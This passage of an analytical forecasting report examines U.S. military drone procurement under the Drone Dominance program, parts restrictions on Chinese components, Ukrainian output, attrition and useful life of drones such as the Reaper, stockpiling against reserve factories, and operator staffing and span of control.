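Officials have usually put this first purchase at 30,000 drones. In a June release reproduced in UAS Vision's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*, Metz said, "We have ordered 30,000." The program's own tracker showed 20,000 that month. Part of the gap came from Napatree, which had finished third but had no contract. Perennial Autonomy later took its place, and an order placed with one more firm would account for the increase to 22,320. In August the program revealed a bonus order for 2,000 drones from Neros. The tracker total seems to exclude these, since Roblin counted Neros as finished after 2,400.

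Adding the bonus brings the total to about 24,300. The remaining 5,700 of the 30,000 drones were probably planned but not covered by signed orders. At $5,000 each, 30,000 drones would use up the $150 million set aside for the round. The program had offered extra orders to firms that delivered early, so officials may have been holding back some of the money for those. The better starting figure for forecasting deliveries is 22,320, because the tracker measures progress against that total.

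The 60,000 drones planned after Gauntlet 2 would be a much larger order, for improved designs. Harper reported that all 11 platforms tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 percent of drones in the first competition had reached 10. Between the June and August readings, firms delivered 10,480 drones in about ten weeks, or roughly 4,500 a month. At that rate, 60,000 would take more than 13 months. To deliver them in 4.5 months, firms would have to average about 13,300 a month.

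The choice of firms makes this harder. Griffon and Ukrainian Defense Drones had completed their first orders, but neither made the Gauntlet 2 leaderboards from which the Pentagon planned to buy. Perennial Autonomy came first in the long-range contest, although in August the tracker showed no deliveries from it. Perennial has production experience, since it has delivered other drones directly to military units. Still, a competition that rewards flying performance can move orders away from firms that have just shown they can deliver. The Pentagon gets better drones, but some production lines may stand idle while others start up.

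### Component shortages and Chinese parts

Roblin attributes the late deliveries mainly to a shortage of parts that comply with the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence law, which restricts Chinese components. He lists sensors, motors, batteries, chips, speed controllers and navigation systems. This is a plausible inference, not a finding from the firms' records. However, Metz told Stone that "the vast majority" of drones bought in an earlier phase probably contained Chinese motors. If he is right, most firms fell behind even though they could still buy the cheapest motors available.

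The rules for later orders are stricter. The program's framework covers thirteen groups of components and tightens in August 2026, February 2027 and August 2027. It aims to exclude parts from "covered countries", chiefly China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A drone can comply with the law and be on the Blue List but still be ineligible for the program.

Motors are the most urgent problem. Each small motor needs roughly 5 to 15 grams of rare-earth magnets, and CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War* cites a Commerce Department estimate that China makes about 90 percent of the world's sintered rare-earth magnets. An order for 60,000 quadcopters needs 240,000 motors, which contain between 1.2 and 3.6 tonnes of magnets. That is a small amount, but few factories outside China turn rare earths into finished magnets and then into cheap motors. Since August 2026 the program has required firms to have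 their motors assembled outside the covered countries. From February 2027 the magnets and windings must also come from outside those countries, and firms must disclose where the rare earths originated.

Batteries pose a similar problem at an earlier stage of production. The August rules still let a firm assemble packs in Ohio from Chinese cells, unless the cells come from CATL, the Chinese battery maker, or another company on a Pentagon list of Chinese military firms. Starting in February, the cells must also come from outside the covered countries. Cell makers elsewhere may still depend on Chinese refining, since China processes about two-thirds of the world's lithium and more than 70 percent of its graphite for battery anodes.

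Electronic speed controllers are small circuit boards that regulate the power reaching each motor. A quadcopter can't fly without them, however many motors its maker has in stock. The supply of flight controllers, which keep the drone stable, is better. The Pentagon banned drones with Chinese flight-control systems in 2020, and by June 2026 War on the Rocks counted 17 American companies making the hardware or software for them. The ban probably helped create that industry, but the industry had six years to develop. Motor makers have had far less time, because the Pentagon only recently closed the exemption that allowed Chinese motors.

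The limit on sensor deliveries depends on the type of sensor. Ukraine and Russia buy ordinary drone cameras from China. Infrared detectors for night use come from a handful of Western plants that take years to expand, so removing the rules on Chinese parts would do little to increase the supply of these detectors. Inspectors have also found Chinese goggles and other control equipment. A shortage of this equipment would matter as much as a shortage of drones, because a pilot cannot fly a first-person-view drone without it.

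Chips may be less of an obstacle than Roblin's list suggests. Metz said semiconductors were a far bigger problem outside the drone program. Starting in February 2027, receivers in navigation modules must come from outside the covered countries, and wider legal restrictions on products containing chips from certain Chinese manufacturers take effect in December 2027.

The Pentagon is spending heavily to increase the supply of drone parts. In August 2026 it conditionally backed an $820 million expansion of component production by the drone maker PDW, according to TechRadar's *America pours $820 million into homegrown drone parts*. The Army is also opening its depots to drone part production, as Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Opens Depots To Drone Part Production To Fill Massive Demand* reports. These investments could make later orders easier to fill, but a newly funded factory is unlikely to help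 much with drones due within a few months.

The Pentagon has good reason to accept the delay, because China could stop supplying motors to an American force that depended on them, possibly in the same crisis for which the Pentagon was buying the drones. But excluding Chinese motors slows deliveries in the near term, and Ukraine's experience gives some idea of how much.

### Ukrainian, Russian and Chinese production

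Ukraine's output has multiplied within a few years. The available figures count different things, so the growth rates they imply are approximate.

| Year | Ukrainian figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 2023 | Up to 10,000 a month | Estimated use of low-cost systems |
| 2024 | Nearly 2 million | Drones under contract |
| 2025 | 4.5 million | First-person-view drones built |
| 2026 | 5 to 7 million | Forecasts for the full year |

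The earliest figure appears in the Congressional Research Service's account of what inspired Replicator, and its date is uncertain. If it describes 2023, monthly numbers rose about fiftyfold in three years, an average of about 11 percent a month. Growth has slowed as the base has become larger. It averaged about 7 percent a month from 2024 to 2025, and Metz's forecast for 2026 implies 2 to 4 percent.

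Estimates for 2026 differ. Novelly (2026), in *Ukraine will build 5M drones in 2026. NATO must learn how*, reported a NATO deputy commander's figure, which was lower than the one Metz gave eleven days later. The commander was counting drones in general and Metz only small attack drones, so the commander's figure should have been larger if both used these terms precisely. A range of 5 to 7 million is safer than either estimate. In November, Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine plans to double drone supplies, triple deep strikes*, reported even larger ambitions.

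Large drones are built in far smaller numbers. Earlier in 2026, Ukraine was building about 300 long-range drones a day, less than a fiftieth of its output of first-person-view drones. An analyst should not apply the growth rate of small quadcopter production to aircraft that need an engine, a large airframe and hundreds of kilometres of range.

Russia also mass-produces small drones. Roblin puts combined Ukrainian and Russian production at "many millions" a year but doesn't give separate figures. This shows that Russia builds far more than America, but it isn't enough to calculate how quickly Russian output grew. Hicks and Sherman recall that production in Ukraine, Russia and Iran had only begun to expand in the summer of 2023. If they are right, Russia too reached mass production within about three years.

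Both countries did this with Chinese parts. CSIS describes every drone in the war as dependent on China for materials or components, and Asia Times names motors and cameras among the parts that both armies buy there. Ukrainian and Russian firms could expand assembly quickly because much of the supply chain already existed. American firms have to expand assembly while their suppliers build new factories. Metz argues that going from nothing to 200,000 drones is harder than growing further once domestic capacity exists. He is probably right, but Ukraine had Chinese suppliers during that first stage, so its growth rate probably overstates how fast the United States can expand production.

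Dependence on Chinese supplies also makes Ukrainian and Russian output less secure than the totals suggest. CSIS warns that even a modest Chinese export control on battery materials could disrupt drone assembly within weeks. A forecast for either country should include a scenario in which China restricts supplies and stocks of imported parts determine how long production can continue.

China could probably build several million small drones a year if its government placed the orders, because its factories already make motors on that scale. Ukraine's expected output for 2026 alone requires 24 to 28 million motors if each drone has four. Chinese factories supply many of these, as well as motors for Russia and for the civilian market, which the Chinese manufacturer DJI dominated by 2023. China would still need warheads, secure radios and military inspections, and its capacity to make parts does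 not show how many armed drones its military has bought. That capacity does make a Chinese buildup of small drones much less likely than an American one to stall for lack of motors or batteries.

### From an order to a delivery forecast

A forecast should begin with signed orders and the rate at which the same firms have recently delivered. If deliveries start at d₀ a month and grow by a fraction g each month, the total after n months is:

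N = d₀ × [(1 + g)ⁿ − 1] / g

If deliveries don't grow, the total is d₀ × n. The table applies this to the 60,000 drones planned after Gauntlet 2. The assumptions are that the Pentagon placed the orders at the end of September 2026, that the first deliveries come three months later, roughly as they did after Gauntlet 1, and that deliveries start at 4,500 a month.

| Monthly growth | Months of deliveries | Last delivery |
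|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | February 2028 |
| 10 percent | 8.9 | September 2027 |
| 20 percent | 7.1 | August 2027 |

Monthly growth of 10 percent is close to Ukraine's average over its three years of fastest growth. Growth of 20 percent a month is possible for a few months, because American output is still small and several firms are expanding at once. To deliver all 60,000 within 4.5 months of the first delivery, firms would need to increase output by about 66 percent every month. Late 2027 is a reasonable central estimate for completing the deliveries, though firms that already had parts and trained workers could finish their shares much sooner.

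The forecaster should then check whether the starting rate still applies. Firms that supplied part of the 4,500 a month may not be part of the new order, and some may still be finishing the old one. The parts rules also matter, because most of these deliveries would fall after the February 2027 deadline. Unless the contracts exempt drones ordered earlier, the forecaster should assume that a firm without an approved source of magnets or battery cells will deliver nothing until it finds one. The forecaster should also estimate a separate date for acceptance, since as of June inspectors had accepted barely a third of the drones shipped.

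Several signs suggest that deliveries will slip:

- Officials answer questions about deliveries with the number on contract, as happened with Replicator.
- Several firms stop at about half of their orders. They may have had enough parts for the first instalment and be waiting for more.
- Drones pile up awaiting inspection, particularly if the same firms' drones remain there for months.
- The buyer replaces a supplier after announcing the winners. Perennial's slot in the first order had still produced no recorded deliveries in August.
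- The target shrinks or moves to an earlier stage. The program first sought more than 300,000 drones. Owen West (2026), then a senior Pentagon adviser on the program, told senators that the aim was to purchase more than 200,000 by January 2028, while the June release spoke of fielding that many by 2027.
- The schedule for later orders becomes crowded. In July Metz expected total orders to reach almost 200,000 by February 2027. With about 90,000 planned through September, that left some 110,000 for a third competition that Harper reported would start only about six months after the second.

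A slow start is weaker evidence of trouble than any of these. By mid-June the program had received 2,960 drones in a little over three months. At that average rate, it would have had about 5,000 by August 25, but the actual number was more than two and a half times as high. The average since the order includes the time firms spend buying parts and setting up their production lines, so a forecaster should give more weight to the latest two or three months.

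## Estimating how long equipment stays useful

Even with steady deliveries, a force stops growing once it loses drones as fast as it receives them. Its size at that point depends on how long each drone lasts. A drone may wear out, be lost in combat or an accident, or stop being worth flying because the enemy has adapted to it. Whichever happens first usually determines how long it lasts.

### The long-run stock

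Suppose a state receives 10,000 drones a month and each one stays useful for exactly 12 months. Nothing leaves service in the first year, so the stock climbs to 120,000. After that, 10,000 old drones leave each month as 10,000 new ones arrive, and the stock stays where it is. With d deliveries a month and an average life of A months, the long-run stock is:

S = d × A

The rule also works when some drones last longer than others. A stock of S drones with an average life of A months loses S/A drones a month, and the stock stops changing when S/A equals d.

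| Average life | Long-run stock at 10,000 deliveries a month |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 10,000 |
| 3 months | 30,000 |
| 12 months | 120,000 |
| 24 months | 240,000 |

If drones leave service at random, as most combat losses do, the stock approaches its limit gradually. Starting from zero, the stock after t months is:

S(t) = d × A × (1 − e^(−t/A))

If the drones lasted 12 months on average, the state would hold about 76,000 after one year, 104,000 after two and 114,000 after three. A forecaster who extended the first year's growth in a straight line would predict 228,000 after three years, twice the correct figure.

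When the three causes act independently and at constant rates, their rates add up:

1/A = 1/A(wear) + 1/A(loss) + 1/A(obsolescence)

A drone that would on average wear out after 60 months, become obsolete after 12 and be lost after two has an average life of 1.67 months. Doubling the time it takes to wear out would add less than a day, while halving the loss rate would add more than a month.

For a one-way drone, A is the average time between delivery and launch, unless the drone becomes unusable in storage first. An army that launches its drones within a month of receiving them never holds more than about a month's deliveries, however fast its factories produce them.

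### Flight hours and design lives

The MQ-9 Reaper, a large propeller-driven drone that the U.S. Air Force uses for surveillance and strikes, has the best-documented design life. The Department of Defense's *MQ-9 Reaper December 2019 SAR* (2019), a report on the program's cost and schedule, assumed that each aircraft would serve for 20 years. Its cost estimates imply that each would fly about 1,870 hours a year, or about 37,000 hours over its life.

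A test of the newer MQ-9B suggests a similar figure. According to Unmanned Systems Technology (2025), General Atomics put the airframe through 120,000 hours of fatigue testing, equal to three lifetimes of 40,000 hours each. Testing several lifetimes gives engineers a safety margin. The result applies only to the structure, so engines and sensors may need replacing much sooner.

Some aircraft use up those hours quickly. Shephard Media's *MQ-9 Reaper clocks record-high flight hours* reported that one Reaper reached 20,000 flight hours in December 2014, less than seven years after its first flight. At that pace, it would have reached 40,000 hours about 14 years after its first flight.

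Most airframes leave service long before then. The 268 aircraft in the fleet of MQ-1 Predators, the Reaper's predecessor, flew about 2.06 million hours, an average of only 7,700 per aircraft. The Air Force retired the Predator in 2018 and gave its missions to the Reaper. It is also retiring the most heavily flown Reapers of the latest version through 2027, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper*. That version first flew in combat in June 2017, so these aircraft will have served for about ten years at most, half the planned 20.

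The Air Force wants the Reaper's successor to have a much shorter life. *MQ-9 Reaper Replacement Requirements Stress A Drone Cheap Enough To Risk Losing* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) describes a requirement for 100 missions and 20 hours of endurance. Even if every mission lasted the full 20 hours, the aircraft would fly only 2,000 hours, a twentieth of the MQ-9B's tested life. The Reaper that reached 20,000 hours made about 16 flights a month. At that pace, the new drone would wear out in about six months, and keeping 500 of them flying would take roughly 80 replacements a month. A short life is reasonable for an aircraft that the enemy will probably shoot down, but poorly suited to years of routine patrols.

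The Collaborative Combat Aircraft appears to have no public design life in flight hours. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Combat Command Planner*, Maj. Gen. Scott Jobe called it a "common misconception" that the aircraft would be attritable. He said the Air Force would reuse them, and mentioned possible lives of 5, 10 or 15 years. Trimble, in *The Debrief*, notes that life expectancy could influence the strength of the landing gear, the endurance of the engine and the sophistication of the autonomy software.

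Some analysts would prefer a one-way aircraft. The Strategist's *The big question over fighter-like drones* argues that it could be much smaller because it would not need to return, and would need no more maintenance than a munition. But Hamilton (2021), in *Comparing the Cost-Effectiveness of Expendable Versus Reusable Small Air Vehicles*, compared the costs of achieving the same military effect with each kind and found reusable ones relatively inexpensive in many cases. Which kind costs less depends on how many flights an aircraft survives, because the money spent on making a drone reusable is wasted if the enemy shoots it down on its first mission.

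Few small drones fly long enough to wear out, but they do age in storage. Lithium batteries gradually lose capacity even when unused, and faster if they are hot or fully charged. A military unit can replace the battery if the design allows it and a spare is available. Larger drones have engines, seals and lubricants that also deteriorate when the aircraft sits idle.

### Flyable storage

The Air Force has planned to limit wear on its Collaborative Combat Aircraft by keeping most of them on the ground. In July 2024 Gen. Kenneth Wilsbach, then the head of Air Combat Command, said they would stay in hangars in "flyable storage" and probably fly about once a month, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Crewed fighters must fly regularly to keep their pilots in practice, while autonomous aircraft need to fly only enough to give their launch crews some practice. Wilsbach expected the plan to reduce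 spending, maintenance and staffing and to make each aircraft last longer.

He was almost certainly right about wear. If each monthly flight lasted two hours, an aircraft would fly 24 hours a year, or 360 hours in 15 years. Even an airframe built for 2,000 hours would easily survive that. Ageing parts or obsolete equipment would end its service before wear did.

The broad plan probably hasn't changed, though the evidence is indirect. In May 2025 the Air Force chose Beale Air Force Base in California as the preferred location for an "aircraft readiness unit" (U.S. Air Force, 2025). The name suggests a unit that keeps aircraft ready for war instead of flying them every day. Designers have also tried to reduce upkeep. A General Atomics executive told FlightGlobal that the company hoped crews would not have to open the YFQ-42A's panels. An Air Force general also asked manufacturers to use common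 components, such as motors, actuators and tires (TWZ, *USAF Wants Collaborative Aircraft Fleet To Stress Parts Commonality For Forward Operations*).

It is unclear whether the Air Force still intends to fly each aircraft once a month. Shephard Media's *Industry makes strides on CCA programme* reports that an experimental unit flew several sorties at Edwards Air Force Base in April 2026 to refine how crews would sustain the aircraft in contested conditions. That exercise could not test the effects of years of storage. The most important test will be whether aircraft that have flown once a month can suddenly fly every day in a war. In the first month, each would make more flights than in two years of storage, and hidden faults could appear across the fleet at the same time.

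A forecaster can reasonably assume that stored aircraft will have negligible wear in peacetime, but it's much less safe to assume that all of them will work when a war begins.

### Losses of small drones in Ukraine

The most widely quoted loss rate for small drones is Ukraine's 10,000 a month in the spring of 2023. The figure comes from *Meatgrinder*, a report by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, according to Forces News' *Ukraine losing 10,000 UAV drones a month as it battles Russia*. According to UAS Vision, RUSI attributed its figures to three unnamed Ukrainian officers interviewed in April and May, and did not break the losses down by model. The figure is therefore an informed estimate and may be far from the true number.

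That August, Yuri Shchyhol, head of Ukraine's state special communications service, said that Ukraine was losing 40 to 45 reconnaissance drones a day, according to Business Insider's *Russia and Ukraine are filling the sky with drones* (2023). That is 1,200 to 1,350 a month, about an eighth of RUSI's estimate.

Both figures could be right because they measure different things. Shchyhol counted only reconnaissance drones, from small commercial quadcopters to large professional aircraft. RUSI's figure covered drones in general. According to The Times' *Death from above* (2024), RUSI's figure included drones that crashed after jamming, drones the Russians shot down, and one-way drones. For reusable drones, Shchyhol's figure is the better guide, although he had an obvious reason to play down losses.

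Calculating an average life from either figure also requires the size of the stock, because average life equals the stock divided by monthly losses (A = S/L). If Ukraine had 5,000 reconnaissance drones in August 2023 and lost 1,300 a month, they lasted about four months on average. If it had 2,000, they lasted about six and a half weeks. The true stock is secret, but at that loss rate Ukraine needed about 1,300 new reconnaissance drones a month just to keep its stock from shrinking.

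These rates are also more than three years old. Ukraine now launches far more drones, so it will lose more even if each one is no easier to shoot down. Losses per flight would better indicate how long a drone lasts, but armies seldom publish them. There is even less evidence for Russia, and China has not fought a recent war that would provide comparable figures.

### Reaper losses over Iran

The Reaper's losses are easier to measure because the size of the fleet is public. The war with Iran began on February 28, 2026. By August 13 the U.S. military had lost at least 45 of its roughly 185 Reapers, according to three unnamed officials in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) also lists 45, but it relies on the August report of what those officials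 said, so it does not independently confirm the figure. It may also omit Reapers lost between August and its October update.

Fleet records provide a better check on part of the total. *USAF Scrambling To Buy What Few MQ-9 Reapers It Can Find* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that the Air Force had 165 Reapers in October 2025 and 135 in mid-May 2026. That drop of 30 closely matches May press reports of nearly 30 losses over Iran. Losses therefore averaged about 12 a month until mid-May and about five a month over the next three months. The slowdown fits a ceasefire in April, after which some strikes resumed.

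The Marine Corps had lost none of its 20 Reapers, so the Air Force presumably lost all 45. Its fleet averaged roughly 143 aircraft over those five and a half months, assuming nothing else changed. Each row of the table gives the average life if the cause listed there were the only one.

| Cause | Average life | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents, weather and failed links | About 60 to 80 years | Three or four lost a year from a fleet of 231 |
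| Planned retirement | 20 years | Service life assumed in 2019 |
| War with Iran | About 17 months | 45 lost in five and a half months |

The number of accidents comes from Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Air Force MQ-9 Reaper fleet falls below operational minimum*. In peacetime, how long a Reaper serves depends on when it is retired. The war cut its average service life by more than 90%.

That 17-month life is specific to this campaign. Newdick and Rogoway point out that commanders sent Reapers deep into Iran and kept them there for hours. An official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that an unknown number of the lost Reapers crashed after their communications links failed. A commander who kept them farther from Iranian air defences would have lost fewer but seen and struck less.

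Earlier changes in the fleet show that simple subtraction can mislead. The Air Force's Reaper fleet fell by 66 in fiscal 2025, from 231 to 165. Defence Industry Europe counts at least seven Reapers shot down over Yemen in March and April 2025, while Trevithick and Altman refer to dozens reportedly downed there over about a year. The Air Force was also retiring old aircraft, so without a list of individual Reapers, nobody can say exactly how much of the fall was due to combat.

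The Air Force can replace very few of these losses. General Atomics told Trevithick and Altman that fewer than ten new MQ-9As were available worldwide, and the Air Force had none in long-term storage. Stassis (2026), in *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans to divest*, cites a Congressional Research Service estimate that restarting the closed production line would take two to three years. The Air Force had planned to keep 140 Reapers through 2035, but it already had fewer in May and probably had about 120 by August. To sustain 140 at the wartime loss rate, it would need about eight new aircraft a month, close to General Atomics' peak output across all its aircraft, reached in 2019. Scanlon (2026), in *US Air Force speeds Reaper successor timeline after Iran losses*, reports that the Air Force has instead brought forward its plans for the cheaper successor.

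### How quickly drones become obsolete

A working drone is useless if the enemy can reliably stop it. By the spring of 2023, Russia had about one major electronic-warfare system for every 10 kilometres of front, most of them meant to defeat drones, according to the RUSI findings in Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses "at 10,000 a month"*. Russian air defences had also become much more effective after crews connected them properly and set them up around fixed positions.

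The dates when new kinds of drone spread are better documented than the dates when old ones stopped working. The Times reported in May 2024 that first-person-view drones had gone from prototypes to dominating the front line in 15 months. Ukraine began adopting terminal guidance on a large scale in 2025, so the basic radio-controlled version was the leading weapon for roughly a year before many units needed something better.

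Twelve months is a reasonable planning figure for how long a small drone stays useful against an active enemy if nobody updates it. This is a judgement based on a few dates, and the true figure could easily be half or twice that. A particular radio could become useless much sooner if the enemy started jamming its frequencies.

Equipment becomes obsolete far more slowly when no capable enemy is adapting to it. The U.S. Army reportedly had close to 4,000 Ravens, four-pound reconnaissance drones, by 2010. It did not announce plans to phase them out until February 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Applying the Raven's record to Ukraine would overestimate a small drone's useful life many times over.

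Combat losses usually reduce a stock gradually, but obsolescence can disable much of it at once. Suppose a state has 120,000 drones that all use the same radio, and the enemy learns to jam it. None of them can fly by radio near the front until the state modifies them. If fitting a new radio takes an hour, the whole stock needs 120,000 hours of work and 120,000 new radios. Buying several designs reduces this risk, although it makes training and repair harder.

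Software can restore some of a drone's value cheaply. An update may improve its navigation when satellite signals fail, help it recognise targets or let it change frequencies more often, provided the drone already has a suitable camera, processor and radio. New parts can overcome some of those hardware limits if the designers left room for them. Maj. Gen. Christopher Niemi told the U.S. Air Force that open designs let engineers add sensors, weapons and software more quickly, and the service wants an open design for the Reaper's successor.

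New software or a new radio cannot easily change a drone's basic performance, such as its speed, range or lifting power, so a state that needs to improve these usually needs a new aircraft. The Reaper is vulnerable partly because it flies slowly and often at low altitude. A small quadcopter that trails a fibre-optic cable has to lift the spool, which leaves less capacity for explosives or batteries.

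### Stockpiles or reserve factories

A government preparing for war can buy drones in advance or pay factories to be ready to build them. Stored drones are available on the first day. A factory needs time to start up, but its drones will be up to date.

Missile defence provides the best recent argument for stockpiles. The Inquirer reported that U.S. forces had used hundreds of THAAD interceptors, which shoot down ballistic missiles, in the war with Iran. Each takes almost three years to build. The Pentagon wants almost 2,600 over five years, but a report by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, found that delivering them would take about 27 years at the current production rate. Paying to keep a spare assembly hall would not have solved this problem, because the long production time includes suppliers' work. The argument for stockpiles also applies to any large drone that takes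 longer to build than the war is likely to last.

A stockpile also needs the right mix of reusable aircraft, one-way aircraft and munitions. In a tabletop exercise by the Mitchell Institute (2025), three teams planned air campaigns using drones called Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Between them, the teams planned to fire enough air-to-air missiles from the drones to use up the available stock in less than seven days. They also worried about running out of one-way versions of the drones. Storing more reusable aircraft would not have solved either problem.

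The case for reserve factories is strongest for small drones that become obsolete quickly. If a design stays useful for 12 months, a state that builds a large stock three years before a war will probably enter it with obsolete weapons. Storage and upkeep also cost money. CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, estimated that combat drones bought for $9 million each would cost $35 billion to $55 billion in total through 2045, and concluded that the purchase price alone gives a very incomplete picture of a weapon's cost.

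The long-run stock rule can help a government compare the two choices. Suppose it expects to use 10,000 one-way drones a month in a war, and its factory would need six months to restart. It must store 60,000 drones to cover those months. If paying to keep workers and parts ready cut the restart to three months, 30,000 would be enough. The table shows how many drones, at $5,000 each, the government must buy each month in peacetime to replace those that become too old. It assumes that the factory reaches its full rate as soon as it restarts.

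| Useful life in storage | Six-month restart | Three-month restart |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5,000 a month, or $300 million a year | 2,500 a month, or $150 million a year |
| 24 months | 2,500 a month, or $150 million a year | 1,250 a month, or $75 million a year |

If the drones last 12 months, keeping the factory ready is worth up to $150 million a year, plus the saving from a smaller initial stock. If they last 24 months, it is worth up to $75 million. The shorter the drones' useful life, the more a government should be willing to pay for a factory that can restart quickly.

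The two choices also overlap. A state that replaces 2,500 drones a month is already running a production line at a quarter of its wartime rate, and that line should be much easier to expand than a closed one. Its units can use the older drones for training. The state can also store motors and frames, which age slowly, and add the latest radios, batteries and software when it needs complete drones. Storing parts would help most where shortages of them limit production, as they appear to in the United States. China probably needs less idle military capacity for small drones because civilian customers already keep its motor and battery factories busy.

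## Estimating how many operators are needed and how fast they can be trained

Stored drones and reserve factories are of little use to a state without people to fly the drones. The number of operators a force needs depends mainly on how many hours its systems must work and how many systems one person can handle. Its supply of operators depends on how many people it can recruit, how many course places and instructors it has, and how long trained people stay.

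### Staffing a control station

A week has 168 hours. If a control station needs someone in the seat all that time, and each person spends 35 hours a week there, the seat takes 4.8 people, or about five. Leave, illness and further training raise the number. For any station or group of stations:

N = s × H / (h × a)

Here N is the number of people, s is the number of seats, H is the hours of coverage per week, h is the hours each person spends in a seat per working week, and a is the share of the year each person is available. The table applies the formula to one seat staffed around the clock.

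| Hours in the seat per week | People needed before leave and training | People needed if these take a fifth of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| 48 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| 72 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

A Reaper needs two people to operate it, a pilot and a sensor operator who works the cameras. Under the first row's assumptions, one continuous patrol needs 12 people for those two jobs alone, and maintainers and other support staff make the total much larger. Working 72 hours a week halves the requirement, but most crews couldn't keep that up for more than a few weeks. A shortage of operators therefore limits a long campaign more than a short one.

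Small attack drones need a different calculation because their crews launch many drones instead of watching one. CSIS describes teams of three to six people in Ukraine. If a team of four launches five drones a day for 20 days a month, it uses 100 a month. An army using 500,000 a month, about as many as Metz expects Ukraine to build each month in 2026, would need 5,000 such teams, or 20,000 people. If each team launched ten a day, the army would need 10,000 people. It is therefore more useful to find out how many drones each team launches than its exact size, although armies rarely publish either.

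### The U.S. Air Force's shortage of drone crews

The longest record of an operator shortage comes from the U.S. Air Force. Demand for its Predator and Reaper drones rose sharply after the September 2001 attacks, and the supply of crews did not keep up. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) found that since fiscal 2016 the service had employed fewer drone crew members than it had authorised. Constant operations and shift work wore crews down. The Air Force paid bonuses to keep them, but officials worried that sensor operators would leave for well-paid private-sector jobs.

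The Air Force's remedy required even more people. In January 2017 it approved a "combat-to-dwell" policy, which would give units regular periods away from combat, and planned to apply it fully by 2024. Giving each crew one month away for every two in combat, for example, would require 50% more crews. GAO found that the Air Force had no overall measure of whether it was on track to recruit and retain enough people for this.

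The training unit was also short of instructors. The Air Force had calculated the number of instructor posts from a 2009 course with 49 training days, but by the time of the audit the course had 83. If teaching work rises in proportion to training days, the unit needed about 69 percent more instructors than it was allowed, and it had not filled all the posts it had. Officials responded by temporarily shortening the course, which produced crews sooner but gave them less training.

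In 2018 Lt. Gen. Steven Kwast, who ran the Air Force's training command, blamed the shortage on the way the service operated its drones. He said that flying one uncrewed aircraft took ten people, whereas a crewed squadron had 1.5 per aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AETC Working to Reduce Number of Airmen Required to Fly RPAs*. The first operational Predators had needed 13.

Kwast's comparison makes drones look more wasteful than they were. His figure of ten people per drone is close to the 9.6 needed to fill two seats around the clock if each person works 35 hours a week. This suggests that he was describing an aircraft on patrol all day, although the article does not explain his count. A fighter flies for only a few hours at a time. If it flew ten hours a week with 1.5 people, it would need 0.15 people per weekly flying hour, while a drone flying 168 hours a week with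 ten people would need only 0.06. Kwast was still right about the total, because an air force that buys drones to watch a place continuously needs crews for every hour.

Air Force officials told GAO that high retention had ended the shortage of drone crews by May 2024. They also said the service had enough instructors, because the number of crews needing training had changed. The service had completed a study of instructor needs in 2021 but had not implemented its results.

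That is the latest official statement on staffing. Retirements and combat losses have since shrunk the Reaper fleet, so a shortage of Reaper crews is now unlikely. The earlier shortage is still a warning to forecasters, because a rich air force took several years to end it despite knowing about the problem and paying people to stay.

### How many systems one person can supervise

The obvious way to need fewer operators is to give each one more drones. The maximum is called the span of control, or "fan-out" in robotics research. Olsen and Goodrich set out the standard estimate in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003):

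Span of control = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a system can work usefully without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long each intervention takes. An operator's span of control is NT/IT + 1 systems. If a drone can fly alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the operator can attend to nine others while it flies, so the span of control is 9/1 + 1, or ten drones.

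This calculation assumes that the drones need help one after another, exactly when the operator becomes free. In practice two may need help together, or the operator may not notice that one of them is in trouble. The waiting-time correction adds the average delay, WT, to each intervention:

Span of control = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With an average wait of two minutes, the same operator can manage 9/3 + 1, or four drones. Doubling the time each drone can fly alone would raise that to seven. Halving the wait, perhaps with a display that makes problems easier to notice, would raise it to between five and six. The wait also grows as the operator takes on more drones, so designers need to measure or simulate it with the number of drones they intend each operator to manage.

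Cummings and Mitchell tested the correction with simulated drones in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008). Including waiting times reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67 percent. Most of the delay came from loss of situation awareness, meaning that operators did not realise a drone needed them. More automation helped, but capacity was still 36 percent lower than the prediction without waiting times when the software acted alone and people stepped in only for exceptions.

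Operators' performance also drops well before they run out of time. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain asked 42 U.S. Navy personnel to redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight while doing other tasks. Those with 16 did significantly worse on three measures of performance and knew less about what was happening. The experiment suggested that performance declines once operators are busy more than about 70 percent of the time. An operator whose drones each need one minute in every ten would reach that level with seven drones, despite having enough time for ten.

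Field trials have since involved much larger numbers of robots. In November 2021, at the final exercise of a swarm program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, one commander directed a mixed swarm of air and ground robots at an urban training site. *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports that the commander's workload, estimated partly from body sensors, often crossed the threshold for overload, yet the commander completed the missions. The answer to the title's question was therefore yes, but the commander gave orders to groups and left the software to divide up the work, rather than checking 100 separate video feeds.

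The number of robots per commander also leaves out other staff. People still had to set out the robots, change their batteries and watch for hazards, so a trial with one commander and 100 robots does not show that a unit could run 100 robots with one soldier.

Combat use in Ukraine has been more modest. In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal article *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* described a unit that used software from the Ukrainian firm Swarmer, usually to fly three drones together, one to scout and two to carry bombs. The mission took three people instead of nine, which is still one person per drone.

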